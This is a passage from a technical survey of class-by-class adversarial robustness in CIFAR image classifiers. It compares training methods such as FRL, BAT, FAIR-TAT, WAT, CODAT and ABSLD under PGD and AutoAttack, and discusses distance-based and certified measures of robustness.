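After the attack, the network labelled almost as many cat images "dog" as "cat". Other animals, including dogs, accounted for 87% of the errors and vehicles for 13%. The proportions were similar before the attack, when dogs accounted for 30% of the errors, compared with 34% afterwards, and vehicles for 14%. For cats, then, the errors on clean images give a fair idea of which classes an attack will push images into, but not of how many images it will cause the network to misclassify.

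An image's background can affect which class an attack pushes it into. Tian and colleagues gave MNIST digits coloured backgrounds and trained new networks on them. Under attack, the networks confused digits that shared a background, although the colours had almost no effect on accuracy under ordinary training. When they put a white background behind the 1,000 test cats, the number still classified correctly under attack rose from 262 to 403. The number misclassified as dogs fell from 254 to 136, but the number misclassified as planes rose from 34 to 76. The network had apparently learned to associate certain backgrounds with certain classes, so the distance between two classes depends on backgrounds as well as on the animals or objects themselves.

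### Removing dogs from the training data

A confusion matrix does not show whether an attacked cat image that was misclassified as a dog could also have been pushed into another class. Tian and colleagues tested this with 200 cat images that a robust network had misclassified as dogs under attack. They removed all dogs from the training set, retrained the network and attacked the cat images again. The retrained network classified 119 of the 200 correctly and misclassified the other 81.

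They had expected the attack to push many images into another wrong class, since several boundaries may lie within the budget. For more than half of these cats, dog seems to have been the only wrong class the attack could reach. But the experiment has no comparison network retrained with the dogs included, and some cats near the boundary would probably have crossed it after any retraining. Tian and colleagues also go too far in concluding that changing the robustness of cats only requires attention to dogs. Even if all 119 gains were due to removing the dogs, they amount to 12% of the test cats, and the attack pushes many others into the frog, deer or bird classes.

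Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, removed four CIFAR-10 classes at a time. With all ten classes, the weakest had a robust error of 81.2%. Without the strong classes car, frog, ship and truck, the weakest still had an error of 80.5%. The cause of its weakness was evidently among the six remaining classes, which included bird, cat, deer and dog.

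When Sun and colleagues trained a network without bird, cat, deer and dog, the highest class error fell to 49.3%. Much of that fall came simply from leaving the weakest classes out of the count. In a similar network that Xu and colleagues trained on all ten classes, the highest error among the other six was 51.5%. The average error for those six classes is better evidence of a real benefit. It was 43.5% in Xu and colleagues' network and 35.7% in Sun and colleagues' network.

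### Training less on attacked dogs

A gentler intervention keeps the dogs but makes the network less robust on them. TRADES training minimises the ordinary loss on clean images plus a penalty for how far an attack can shift the network's probabilities. A weight β, normally 6, sets the importance of the penalty. Tian and colleagues gave each class its own β and lowered only the one for dogs, from 6 to 0.5. Under their sharpened PGD, robust accuracy changed as follows:

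| Class | β = 6 for dogs | β = 0.5 for dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 26.2% | 33.6% |
| Dog | 43.0% | 34.1% |

The penalty keeps the decision boundary away from dog images, partly by moving it closer to cat images. Reducing the penalty lets the boundary move back towards the dogs, which makes cats more robust and dogs less so. The two classes end up almost equally robust, but their average falls slightly, from 34.6% to 33.9%. The change may still be worth making if errors on cats are more serious than errors on dogs.

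A later defence shifted much more error from one class to another. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) trained a network to give special protection to cats. The clean error on cats fell from 40.1% to 11.1%, but the share of dogs that the network classified as cats rose from 13.6% to 44.3%. Robust errors moved in the same directions. The cat row of the confusion matrix shows only the improvement, because the harm appears in the dog row, under the cat column.

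### False positives as a sign of vulnerability

Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, propose to count such errors against the class that receives them. Their Class False Positive Score for a class c is

CFPS(c) = images wrongly assigned to c / all misclassified images

With ten classes, an even distribution would give each a score of 0.1. They computed the scores for six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-169, PreActResNet-18, WideResNet-70-16 and DINOv2.

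On clean images, cat and plane drew the most false positives, while bird, deer and dog drew relatively few despite having the lowest accuracies. The study shows these results in charts without exact values. In the workshop version, Medi and colleagues plot the scores on a scale that runs to 0.5, five times the even share. Cat also had the highest score when the images had noise, blur or other common defects.

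They then attacked the networks with untargeted PGD-20 at 8/255 and averaged the confusion matrices. Deer had the fewest correctly classified images, but cat received the most misclassified ones. In a separate test on the ResNet-50, targeted PGD-20 at 2/255 succeeded more often with cat as the target than with deer. The untargeted counts alone could not show that cat was easier to reach.

Cat was the weakest class in all twenty of Tian and colleagues' rankings. Its accuracy may be better here because these networks predict "cat" more readily, which would make them get more cats right but also label more dogs and deer as cats, much as the network trained to protect cats does. Medi and colleagues suggest instead that cat images vary so much that the region for "cat" has a complicated shape, with boundaries close to almost every other class, but they did not test this.

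The score adds information to the class accuracies only if the confusion matrix is asymmetrical. In a perfectly symmetrical matrix, as many images would be misclassified into each class as out of it, so the class with the lowest accuracy would have the highest score. The matrices of Tian and colleagues are only roughly symmetrical, so the two counts can differ somewhat, and they clearly differ for deer in Medi and colleagues' networks.

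Whether false positives make a class "vulnerable" depends on what the attacker wants. When an attack turns a dog into a cat, the network has misclassified a dog. The number of images misclassified as cats matters if the attacker wants the answer "cat", just as the number misclassified as harmless matters if the attacker is hiding malware. The score is a class's share of all errors, not a rate, so a class that receives 40 of 100 errors scores 0.4, while one that receives 1,000 of 5,000 scores only 0.2.

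### Balance Adversarial Training

Sun and colleagues tried to even out both the rows and the columns during training. Their source-class fairness means that images of every class should be about equally hard to attack, which they measure by the average number of small PGD steps needed to cause an error, up to a limit of 1,000. Target-class fairness means that attacked images should spread evenly over the possible wrong answers, and they measure it by how far the actual distribution is from uniform.

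In a ResNet-18 with PGD training, classes whose images took more attack steps to misclassify were more robust, as expected. Classes that attacked images were more often pushed into tended to be less robust. A nearly symmetrical confusion matrix would also produce this second pattern, so it does not show that receiving more errors makes a class less robust.

Balance Adversarial Training (BAT) stops the attack on each training image as soon as the network misclassifies it, so images that are harder to attack receive more steps. It keeps the last version the network classified correctly and the first it misclassified, which lie on either side of the decision boundary. To improve target-class fairness, BAT adds a loss term that pushes the network's probabilities on both versions towards being equal for all classes.

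On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 with PGD-20 and reported these error rates:

| Training | Average robust error | Highest class error |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 52.9% | 81.2% |
| TRADES | 47.4% | 73.8% |
| BAT | 44.5% | 70.3% |

Without the target-class term, BAT's highest class error was 73.9%, almost the same as TRADES's. All of BAT's advantage over TRADES on the weakest class therefore depends on that term, which flattens the probabilities. Flat probabilities can make PGD overstate robustness, as label smoothing did, so PGD alone is a poor test of this method. Sun and colleagues also ran AutoAttack but used PGD-20 for their main comparison.

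### Training on targeted attacks

*FAIR-TAT* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2024) uses false positives to choose the target classes for attacks during training. For each image, the method draws a wrong class at random, favouring classes with a high false positive score, and runs PGD towards it. A network that misclassifies too many images as cats therefore trains on more images attacked towards "cat".

The method also gives each class its own perturbation budget during training, (0.5 + r) · ε, where r is the class's current robust accuracy on the training images. The model is therefore trained on milder attacks for weak classes. With ε = 8/255, a class at 20% gets 5.6/255 and a class at 70% gets 9.6/255. The rule comes from *CFA*, one of several training methods designed to protect weak classes.

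They compared the results on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, using PGD, Square Attack and AutoAttack at 8/255. Each cell gives the average accuracy and then that of the weakest class, in per cent, over five training runs:

| Training | PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 48.2 / 19.6 | 51.3 / 19.4 | 45.7 / 15.4 |
| FAIR-TAT | 46.6 / 19.7 | 51.8 / 26.7 | 45.0 / 18.7 |
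| TRADES | 52.9 / 25.9 | 54.0 / 22.4 | 49.8 / 18.7 |
| FAIR-TAT with TRADES | 52.3 / 25.5 | 52.6 / 26.1 | 48.6 / 20.8 |
| BAT with TRADES | 49.8 / 22.1 | 52.3 / 23.8 | 45.9 / 18.7 |

Under PGD, FAIR-TAT does not improve accuracy on the weakest class. Under AutoAttack, it adds 3.3 points to ordinary adversarial training and 2.1 to TRADES for that class, more than the variation between runs would easily explain. Testing only with PGD would have missed an improvement here rather than shown a false one. Average accuracy under AutoAttack falls by about a point or less. FAIR-TAT also raises clean accuracy from 83.5% to 85.5% overall, and from 66.8% to 71.3% for the weakest class.

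In the TRADES row, Square Attack is weaker than PGD on average but stronger on the weakest class, where it leaves 22.4% accuracy and PGD leaves 25.9%. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack beating a white-box one as a sign of masked gradients, and in this row that sign appears only in the class figures.

Under AutoAttack, BAT's weakest class does no better than with TRADES alone, and BAT's average is about four points lower. Another table in the paper gives an even lower average, 44.1%. Flat probabilities are probably not the only reason for BAT's poor results. BAT was already behind TRADES under PGD, and its weakest class lost 3.4 points when AutoAttack replaced PGD, compared with 7.2 for TRADES. The network and training settings also differed from those of Sun and colleagues, who had measured 29.7% for BAT's weakest class under PGD-20.

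The evidence for choosing targets by false positives is weak. With class-specific budgets, it gave the weakest class 19.7% accuracy under PGD, compared with 18.4% for uniformly drawn targets. With the same budget for every class, uniform targets did better, 19.0% to 17.7%. Both differences are about the size of the variation between runs. The tables give only accuracies by true class, so they do not show whether the trained networks classify fewer attacked images as "cat".

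## Training methods that protect weak classes and the attacks that judge them, 2021 onwards

FAIR-TAT and Balance Adversarial Training are among the methods that modify adversarial training to help weak classes. These methods usually rely on PGD both to make the training images and to test the trained network. The improvement measured with PGD is often smaller under AutoAttack, but it rarely disappears.

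### The training budget

Ma and colleagues found that a larger training budget helped the ship class and hurt the cat class in their CIFAR-10 networks. Ahn's *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models* describes a similar experiment on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Ahn trained a small network, ResNet-9, with PGD and with TRADES at seven budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, and tested each trained network with PGD-20 at 8/255.

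Average robust accuracy rose with the training budget up to 8/255, then levelled off with PGD training and fell with TRADES. Average clean accuracy fell across the whole range of budgets. The standard deviation of the class accuracies grew with the budget, both on clean images and under attack.

Part of the growth under attack is probably another effect of saturation, because a network trained at 1/255 gets few images right under an attack eight times as large. The clean figures don't have this problem, and their standard deviation was 12.7 points with ordinary training and 21.6 with PGD training at 8/255.

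Larger training budgets affected chairs and foxes very differently. Clean accuracy on chairs stayed close to that of an ordinary network even at a training budget of 16/255, and robust accuracy rose until the budget reached 6/255. Clean accuracy on foxes fell below 20% with PGD training at large budgets, and robust accuracy stayed below 5% at every budget.

Ahn attributes much of this to overfitting. The network trained with PGD at 1/255 reached over 80% robust accuracy on the fox images in its training set and 0% on those in the test set. But the training figure was probably measured with the 1/255 attack used in that run, and if so, the test attack's larger budget explains some of the difference.

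### Attacking a single class in training

The training attack can also leave some classes alone. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, trained ten copies of a ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10, but in each copy they attacked the images of only one class. They used PGD-7 with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 for training and AutoAttack for testing. These are the robust accuracies, in per cent, for three of the ten copies and for a network with attacks on every class:

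| Class | Only cars attacked | Only birds attacked | Only cats attacked | All ten attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 28 | 33 | 41 | 77 |
| Car | 94 | 57 | 61 | 85 |
| Bird | 9 | 80 | 28 | 53 |
| Cat | 3 | 12 | 50 | 41 |
| Deer | 6 | 12 | 16 | 60 |
| Dog | 9 | 24 | 25 | 53 |
| Frog | 8 | 28 | 28 | 77 |
| Horse | 32 | 45 | 50 | 79 |
| Ship | 24 | 41 | 37 | 81 |
| Truck | 35 | 56 | 53 | 81 |
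| Average of the nine others | 17.1 | 34.3 | 37.8 | |

Without adversarial training, robust accuracy was close to 0% in every class. Attacking only the car images during training raised it to 17.1% on the other nine classes, and attacking only the cat images raised it to 37.8%. Some of the robustness a network learns on one class therefore carries over to classes that were not attacked in training.

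Losch and colleagues found that the most helpful classes to attack during training were generally the hard ones, about which an ordinary network is least certain. Classes similar to the attacked one did not benefit most. For example, trucks reached 35% when the training attack altered cars and 56% when it altered birds. When they attacked several classes at once, choosing the hardest ones worked better than choosing at random. Attacking half of the training data recovered most of the robustness of full adversarial training, even on a 200-class selection from ImageNet. However, the advantage of hard examples shrank on more complex datasets.

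The class ranking partly stayed the same despite these changes. Cats were the weakest class, or tied for weakest, in all nine copies in which they were not the attacked class. Cars were the most robust of the unattacked classes in eight of the nine copies in which they were not attacked. Because the training attack differed so much between copies, this is further evidence that the data largely determine the ranking.

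But the training attack can also change the ranking. When it altered only cats, their robust accuracy reached 50%, compared with 16% for deer. In all ten copies, the attacked class was more robust than when every class was attacked, by 8 points for dogs and 27 for birds. A likely reason is that training moved the decision boundary away from the attacked class's images, and there were no attacks on neighbouring classes to move it back. The network may also have learned to treat the attack's pattern as a sign of that class, much as FGSM-trained networks learned to infer the label from the attack.

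### Fair Robust Learning

Xu and colleagues used their split between standard error and boundary error in one of the first methods for evening out the classes, Fair Robust Learning (FRL, 2021). It works as follows:

1. Start from a network that already has adversarial training, and set aside 300 training images per class for validation.
2. Measure each class's standard error on the validation images, and its boundary error under PGD.
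3. Compare both errors with the average over all classes. If a class exceeds the average by more than a tolerance of, say, 5 points, give that error more weight in the training loss, in proportion to the excess.
4. Train further with the new weights, then return to step 2.

Extra weight alone did little for boundary error. When Xu and colleagues gave the boundary error of deer up to 4.5 times the normal weight, it fell, but the standard error of deer rose. Raising the training budget for deer to as much as 2.5 times its normal size lowered the boundary error without that cost. A second version of FRL therefore changes each class's budget instead of the weight on its boundary error:

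new budget = old budget × exp(α · (boundary error − tolerance))

Here α is a small constant, and no budget may exceed 16/255. As printed, the rule doesn't subtract the average, so it enlarges the budget of any class with a boundary error above the tolerance. In the PGD-trained network that Xu and colleagues had measured, all ten classes, even cars, had a boundary error above the tolerance.

They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255. These are the error rates, in per cent, with a tolerance of 5 points:

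| Training | Highest standard error of a class | Average robust error | Highest robust error of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 33.8 | 56.4 | 82.7 |
| TRADES | 39.1 | 49.3 | 77.6 |
| FRL, weights only | 22.5 | 57.6 | 73.3 |
| FRL, budgets only | 24.9 | 51.9 | 75.5 |
| FRL, weights and budgets | 26.8 | 52.7 | 69.5 |

The combined version of FRL lowered the weakest class's robust error by 13.2 points, from 82.7% to 69.5%, and also lowered the average error. TRADES is a fairer comparison, because FRL borrows its loss from TRADES. Compared with TRADES, the weakest class's error was 8.1 points lower, but the average error was 3.4 points higher. The weakest class's error was still 16.8 points above the average.

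### Tuning and testing with the same attack

FRL uses PGD to generate the training images, to decide which classes need help, and to test the result. A procedure guided by PGD's results can increase the share of a class's images that are truly robust, or only the share that are vulnerable but on which PGD fails.

Suppose 15% of cat images are truly robust and PGD misses successful attacks on another 5%, so the measured robustness is 20%. One adjustment raises the truly robust share to 18%, for a measured 23%. Another leaves it at 15% but raises the missed share to 12%, for a measured 27%. A procedure guided by PGD selects the second adjustment, and a PGD test also scores it higher. Testing on new images does not solve the problem, because PGD will miss successful attacks on those too.

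The danger is greatest when a method flattens the network's scores, as label smoothing does, or otherwise makes its gradients less useful. There is no obvious reason why changing only the class weights or budgets would do this, but only a different attack can show whether it has happened. Losch and colleagues avoided the problem when selecting a network by running AutoAttack on a tenth of the test images to choose which version to keep. They then ran it on the other nine tenths to measure that version's accuracy.

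### Four later methods

*CFA* (2023), short for class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training, gives weak classes smaller training budgets, a rule that FAIR-TAT adopted and the opposite of FRL's approach. It also sets the strength of the TRADES penalty for each class and averages the network's parameters during training, with a threshold for the robustness of the weakest classes.

The case for FRL's direction seems somewhat stronger if the aim is to help the weakest class. Single-class training takes that direction to an extreme, and it made the attacked class more robust every time. Ma and colleagues found that larger budgets hurt cats, but they raised the budget for every class at once, including the cats' neighbours, so their finding does not contradict this.

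In *WAT*, which stands for worst-class adversarial training, the weights depend on the whole history of training. Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, treat training as a repeated game against an opponent who picks the class with the highest loss. After each pass through the data, they measure every class's loss on validation images and set its weight in proportion to

exp(η · sum of the class's validation losses so far)

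If η = 0.1 and the loss in every pass is 2.0 for cats and 1.0 for cars, cats have about 7.4 times the weight of cars after 20 passes. The method also treats the average over all classes as an extra class in the game, so the average always has some weight in training. At the end, the method keeps the version of the network with the lowest validation loss on its worst class.

CODAT, the method of *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, replaces this gradual adjustment with a formula. It assumes that the mix of classes may shift away from equal shares by a limited amount, η, and trains for the most harmful shift. This works out to minimising

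average class loss + √(η · variance of the class losses)

The second term penalises differences between classes directly. With ten classes and the paper's setting of η = 0.3, a class whose loss is one standard deviation above the average gets a weight of about 0.155 instead of 0.1, and a class one standard deviation below gets about 0.045.

The formula gives a negative weight to any class more than 1.8 standard deviations below the average, or more than 1.1 with η = 0.8, the setting for a wider network. Training would then push the network to do worse on its easiest class. The weights represent shares of the data, which cannot be negative, so in these cases the formula no longer solves the original problem. The paper's derivation does not address this flaw.

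Anti-bias soft label distillation (ABSLD), from *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, changes the training labels. In distillation, a small student network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger teacher, here a robust network. ABSLD gives each class its own temperature for the teacher's scores. If the student's loss on a class is above average, ABSLD lowers that class's temperature, which sharpens its labels and strengthens the student's training on it.

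If a teacher model scores an image of a cat 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for ship, the lowest permitted temperature, 0.5, produces a label that is 88% cat, and the highest, 5, produces one that is 42% cat. Clean and attacked images have separate temperatures.

A simpler experiment without a teacher supports the idea. Under AutoAttack, a ResNet-18 trained with the same label smoothing for every class had 18.0% accuracy on its weakest class. Adjusting the smoothing class by class raised this to 25.7%, while average accuracy fell from 47.2% to 46.1%.

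### The methods under PGD and AutoAttack

The ABSLD paper also tests most of the earlier methods on the same ResNet-18 network and CIFAR-10 dataset. Because the weakest class's accuracy fluctuates so much during training, the paper keeps the version of each method with the best mean of average and weakest-class robust accuracy. Each cell gives the average accuracy, then the weakest class's accuracy, in per cent. RSLAD is the distillation method that ABSLD extends, and DAFA is Lee and colleagues' method, which sets weights and budgets to trade robustness between similar classes.

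| Training | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Fall in the weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 49.3 / 21.0 | 46.4 / 16.8 | 4.2 |
| TRADES | 51.8 / 30.4 | 48.2 / 25.9 | 4.5 |
| FRL | 49.1 / 31.7 | 46.5 / 28.1 | 3.6 |
| Balance Adversarial Training | 49.6 / 22.7 | 48.2 / 20.7 | 2.0 |
| CFA | 54.4 / 33.3 | 50.4 / 26.7 | 6.6 |
| WAT | 49.1 / 35.8 | 46.0 / 29.5 | 6.3 |
| DAFA | 51.9 / 35.6 | 48.1 / 29.0 | 6.6 |
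| RSLAD | 54.0 / 28.5 | 51.3 / 25.5 | 3.0 |
| ABSLD | 54.5 / 36.5 | 50.3 / 31.0 | 5.5 |

Ranking the methods by their weakest class gives almost the same order under PGD and AutoAttack. ABSLD, WAT and DAFA come first, second and third under both attacks, and only FRL and CFA swap places. CFA is 1.6 points ahead of FRL under PGD and 1.4 behind under AutoAttack. Pethick and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.5 points between training runs, so these leads don't show which method is better in general, and neither does WAT's lead over DAFA.

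How much of a method's gain under PGD remains under AutoAttack depends on the baseline. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, CFA improves the weakest class by 12.3 points under PGD and 9.9 under AutoAttack, so about 80% of the gain remains. But this test uses a version of CFA built on TRADES, and compared with TRADES, its gain falls from 2.9 points to 0.8. Against the same baseline, WAT's gain falls from 5.4 points to 3.6, while FRL's rises from 1.3 to 2.2. It was reasonable to worry about tuning and testing FRL with PGD, but these figures do not support that worry.

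ABSLD learns from a large robust teacher, an advantage that FRL, CFA and WAT lack. RSLAD uses the same kind of teacher without the class temperatures, and ABSLD beats it on the weakest class by 8.0 points under PGD and 5.5 under AutoAttack. Adding class weights and larger budgets for weak classes to ABSLD raised its accuracy on the weakest class further, to 35.0% under AutoAttack, with an average of 49.2%. This is more evidence for FRL's choice to give weak classes larger budgets.

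The row for Balance Adversarial Training is doubtful. Its average of 48.2% under AutoAttack is higher than the 47.5% that the same paper reports under a 30-step attack on the margin loss, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack.

CODAT is missing from this comparison, but its own paper tests it against WAT on several datasets, using PGD with 100 steps. These are the gains in the weakest class over ordinary adversarial training, in percentage points:

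| Dataset and network | WAT, PGD-100 | WAT, AutoAttack | CODAT, PGD-100 | CODAT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.3 | 12.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 10.3 | 8.0 | 15.7 | 11.1 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 11.1 | 6.6 |
| STL-10, ResNet-18 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 7.5 |

On CIFAR-10, WAT and CODAT each keep most of their gain under AutoAttack. On SVHN, WAT loses three quarters of its gain and CODAT loses about 40%. On STL-10 both gains grow, because ordinary adversarial training loses more accuracy on its weakest class than either method does. PGD therefore understates both methods' gains on STL-10, as it did FAIR-TAT's.

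The ranking of methods changes more in these tests than in the ABSLD paper. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18, CFOL ranked third of seven methods for accuracy on the weakest class under PGD, behind CODAT and WAT, but fifth under AutoAttack, behind FRL and TRADES. Anyone comparing CFOL with TRADES using PGD alone would have chosen CFOL, which protects the weakest class less well.

Li and Liu's own results also show WAT's lead shrinking, in this case over the class-weighted loss of Benz and colleagues. Under PGD-100, WAT's accuracy on its weakest class was 36.6%, which was 2.8 points higher than the other method's. Under AutoAttack it was 30.1%, only 0.9 points higher. The stronger argument for WAT is its average accuracy, which remained 5.7 points higher.

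### A measure that exaggerates small gains

The CODAT paper combines average and weakest-class accuracy in a single number, the fairness elasticity coefficient. The coefficient is the exponential of the sum of two terms: the weakest class's gain divided by its baseline accuracy, and the relative change in average accuracy. A value above 1 means that the weakest class's relative gain outweighs any relative loss in the average.

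Dividing by a baseline close to zero turns a small gain into a large coefficient. On CIFAR-100 under PGD-100, Balance Adversarial Training has a coefficient of 3.25, the highest of all methods and far above CODAT's 2.05 on CIFAR-10. Most of it comes from a rise in weakest-class accuracy from 2% to 4%, or from two correct test images to four.

Ahn's comparison on CIFAR-100 has a similar problem. Nine methods and combinations, including CFA and FRL, all left the weakest class with 0% or 1% accuracy under PGD-20, so this measure barely distinguishes them. FRL lowered the standard deviation of the class accuracies from 16.4 points with TRADES to 13.9, but average robust accuracy also fell, from 19.6% to 15.9%. The ratio of the standard deviation to the average rose from 0.83 to 0.87, so the classes became closer in percentage points mainly because the network became less robust overall.

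### Distillation without the original data

The largest falls among these methods occur when the student network never sees the original training images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *FERD*, study this case, in which a generator network produces artificial images for distillation. Their method makes more images of the classes that the teacher finds hard to defend, and it spreads the training attacks more evenly over the possible wrong answers. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, average and weakest-class accuracy were:

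| Training | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ZSKT | 43.1 / 23.5 | 17.2 / 2.2 |
| Fast | 54.7 / 37.0 | 33.2 / 17.6 |
| DFHL | 51.2 / 36.9 | 36.4 / 18.5 |
| FERD | 55.1 / 38.6 | 39.3 / 19.6 |

FERD's accuracy on its weakest class is 19 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, and ZSKT's falls almost to zero. FERD still has the highest weakest-class accuracy of the four methods, but it leads the next method by only 1.6 points under PGD and 1.1 under AutoAttack.

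FERD has higher accuracy on its weakest class than ABSLD under PGD (38.6% to 36.5%), but much lower accuracy under AutoAttack (19.6% to 31.0%). The figures come from different papers, so small differences would mean little, but a reversal this large is hard to dismiss.

FERD's training attack pushes the teacher's predictions towards equal probabilities, which might also flatten the student's scores and so weaken PGD. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the other three methods also lose a great deal without using this attack. Training on artificial images is a more likely common cause, though Li and colleagues do not test this.

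### Classes with few training images

All the results so far were obtained with balanced or nearly balanced training data, but in many real collections a few classes supply most of the images. Xian, Yang and Yu tested ten training methods in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (May 2026), using a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. The common classes are called the head and the rare ones the tail.

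Their own method, MCAT, has two parts. It discourages the training attack from producing images whose internal features look unlike those of any real image in the class. It also keeps the directions that the network associates with the different classes evenly spaced, so that common classes do not crowd out rare ones. A selection of the results, in per cent:

| Training | Overall, PGD-20 | Overall, AutoAttack | Tail, PGD-20 | Tail, AutoAttack |
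|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 27.4 | 24.6 | 12.9 | 11.2 |
| TRADES | 28.9 | 25.9 | 13.8 | 12.1 |
| AWP | 30.5 | 27.3 | 15.0 | 13.1 |
| RoBal | 32.1 | 29.1 | 16.3 | 13.2 |
| MCAT | 37.1 | 34.6 | 22.3 | 20.0 |

Overall accuracy mostly reflects the common classes. Ordinary adversarial training has an overall accuracy of 24.6% under AutoAttack but a class average of only 15.6%, so the common classes must also supply more of the test images. The class average is the better measure for a user who cares about every class equally, and MCAT raises it to 27.4%.

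With ordinary adversarial training, PGD overstates robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack by 1.7 points on the tail classes and 2.8 points overall. The proportional drop is larger on the tail, where AutoAttack breaks 13% of the images that survive PGD, compared with 10% across all classes. The difference is much larger for RoBal, a method designed for unbalanced data, where AutoAttack breaks 19% of the surviving tail images and 9% of all surviving images.

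RoBal's advantage on the tail over AWP, a general method that does not target rare classes, shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.1 under AutoAttack. MCAT keeps almost all of its lead on the tail over ordinary adversarial training, which is 9.4 points under PGD and 8.8 under AutoAttack. The standard deviation between MCAT's training runs is below half a point.

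## Measuring class robustness by distance or certificate instead of one attack, 2020 to 2026

Most class-by-class figures come from fixing a perturbation budget and counting the images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. An alternative is to measure how far each image is from the decision boundary. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) compared classes by this distance, and also compared groups of people in photographs, by race and by gender. It appeared in the same year as the first class-by-class breakdowns of PGD results.

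### The share of images beyond a distance

For a class c and a distance t, Nanda and colleagues calculate

share(c, t) = (correctly classified images of c that lie farther than t from the boundary) / (all images of c)

and plot it against t. At t = 0 the share is the class's clean accuracy. At t = ε it is the class's true robust accuracy for that budget, so a test with a fixed budget estimates a single point on the curve.

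The curves of two classes can cross. Suppose class P has 90% clean accuracy, and the Euclidean distances of its correctly classified images are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Class Q has 70% clean accuracy, with distances spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| Distance | Class P | Class Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 52.5% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 35% |

Class P is more robust than class Q at a budget of 0.2, but Q is more robust at 0.5, the usual Euclidean budget for CIFAR-10. The curves cross at about 0.36. Even a perfect attack would rank them differently at the two budgets, and both rankings would be correct.

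A curve also avoids saturation, because it shows differences at distances well below the usual budgets. This matters a great deal for the networks Nanda and colleagues studied, which had ordinary training. The median distance in their simplest model was 0.40 on CIFAR-10 and 0.10 on CIFAR-100.

Nanda and colleagues reduce each curve to one number by taking the area under it, then compare that area with the area for all the other groups. They call a large difference robustness bias. The area equals the average distance to the boundary, with misclassified images counted as zero, and in the example it is 0.45 for P and 0.70 for Q. Using an average is slightly awkward, because they had argued for counting the images beyond a given distance instead of averaging distances the way earlier fairness research had. Their formal definition of bias also considers only correctly classified images, but the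 curve divides by all the images in the group. A group can therefore have a small area just because the network often misclassifies its images without an attack.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) had proposed such curves for whole models, and *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) recommended them as the standard tool, while noting that they take a lot of computation. The choice of budget does not always change the ranking of models much. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) ranked CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at Euclidean budgets of 0.3 and 0.7, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 means the same order.

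### Upper limits from minimum-distance attacks

Exact distances are easy to compute only for simple models. If the score difference f between two classes is linear in the image, the distance to their boundary is |f| divided by the length of the gradient of f. The DeepFool attack applies this formula to networks by treating the network as linear around the current image, taking the shortest step to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeating until the predicted class changes. The Carlini and Wagner attack instead minimises the size of the change to the image plus a penalty that disappears once the predicted class is wrong.

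Either way, a successful attack gives an upper limit on the distance, since a shorter change might also have worked. One run per image therefore gives an upper limit on the whole curve.

Nanda and colleagues checked both attacks against exact distances in multinomial logistic regression, a linear model. They divided five datasets into 151 groups by class, and by race or gender where the data had such labels. For each group, they tested only whether it was more or less robust than the rest. The result from each attack matched the result from the exact distances for 125 groups, or 83%.

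Nanda and colleagues regard this as support for using attacks, but the agreement is surprisingly low, given that a coin toss would agree about half the time. Logistic regression has flat boundaries, so DeepFool's approximation should be almost exact there, and they do not explain the 26 disagreements. On five neural networks, the two attacks agreed in 708 of 755 cases, or 94%. This suggests that the choice between them matters little, but both could be wrong in the same direction.

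Stronger attacks lower the upper limits on measured robustness. Scionis and colleagues select several minimum-distance attacks and divide a fixed number of network evaluations among them, giving more to the attacks that improve most with extra evaluations. With 4,000 evaluations per image, the attacks they selected for Euclidean distance matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences that they had not used to make the selection. AutoAttack needed up to 7,566 evaluations for a single perturbation budget.

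### Lower limits from randomised smoothing

For lower limits, Nanda and colleagues used randomised smoothing, the certified defence that Xu and colleagues had also broken down by class. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent answer. *Position* (2025) gives the certified distance as

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, a is a lower confidence limit on the probability of the most frequent class, and b is an upper confidence limit on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, an image with limits of 0.90 and 0.10 is certified to a distance of 0.32, and an image with limits of 0.99 and 0.01 is certified to 0.58, so only the second would count as certified at a budget of 0.5.

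The guarantee is statistical because it rests on a sample of noisy copies. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, about ten in 10,000 could be wrong. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) found that more noise allows larger certified distances but lowers accuracy at small distances.

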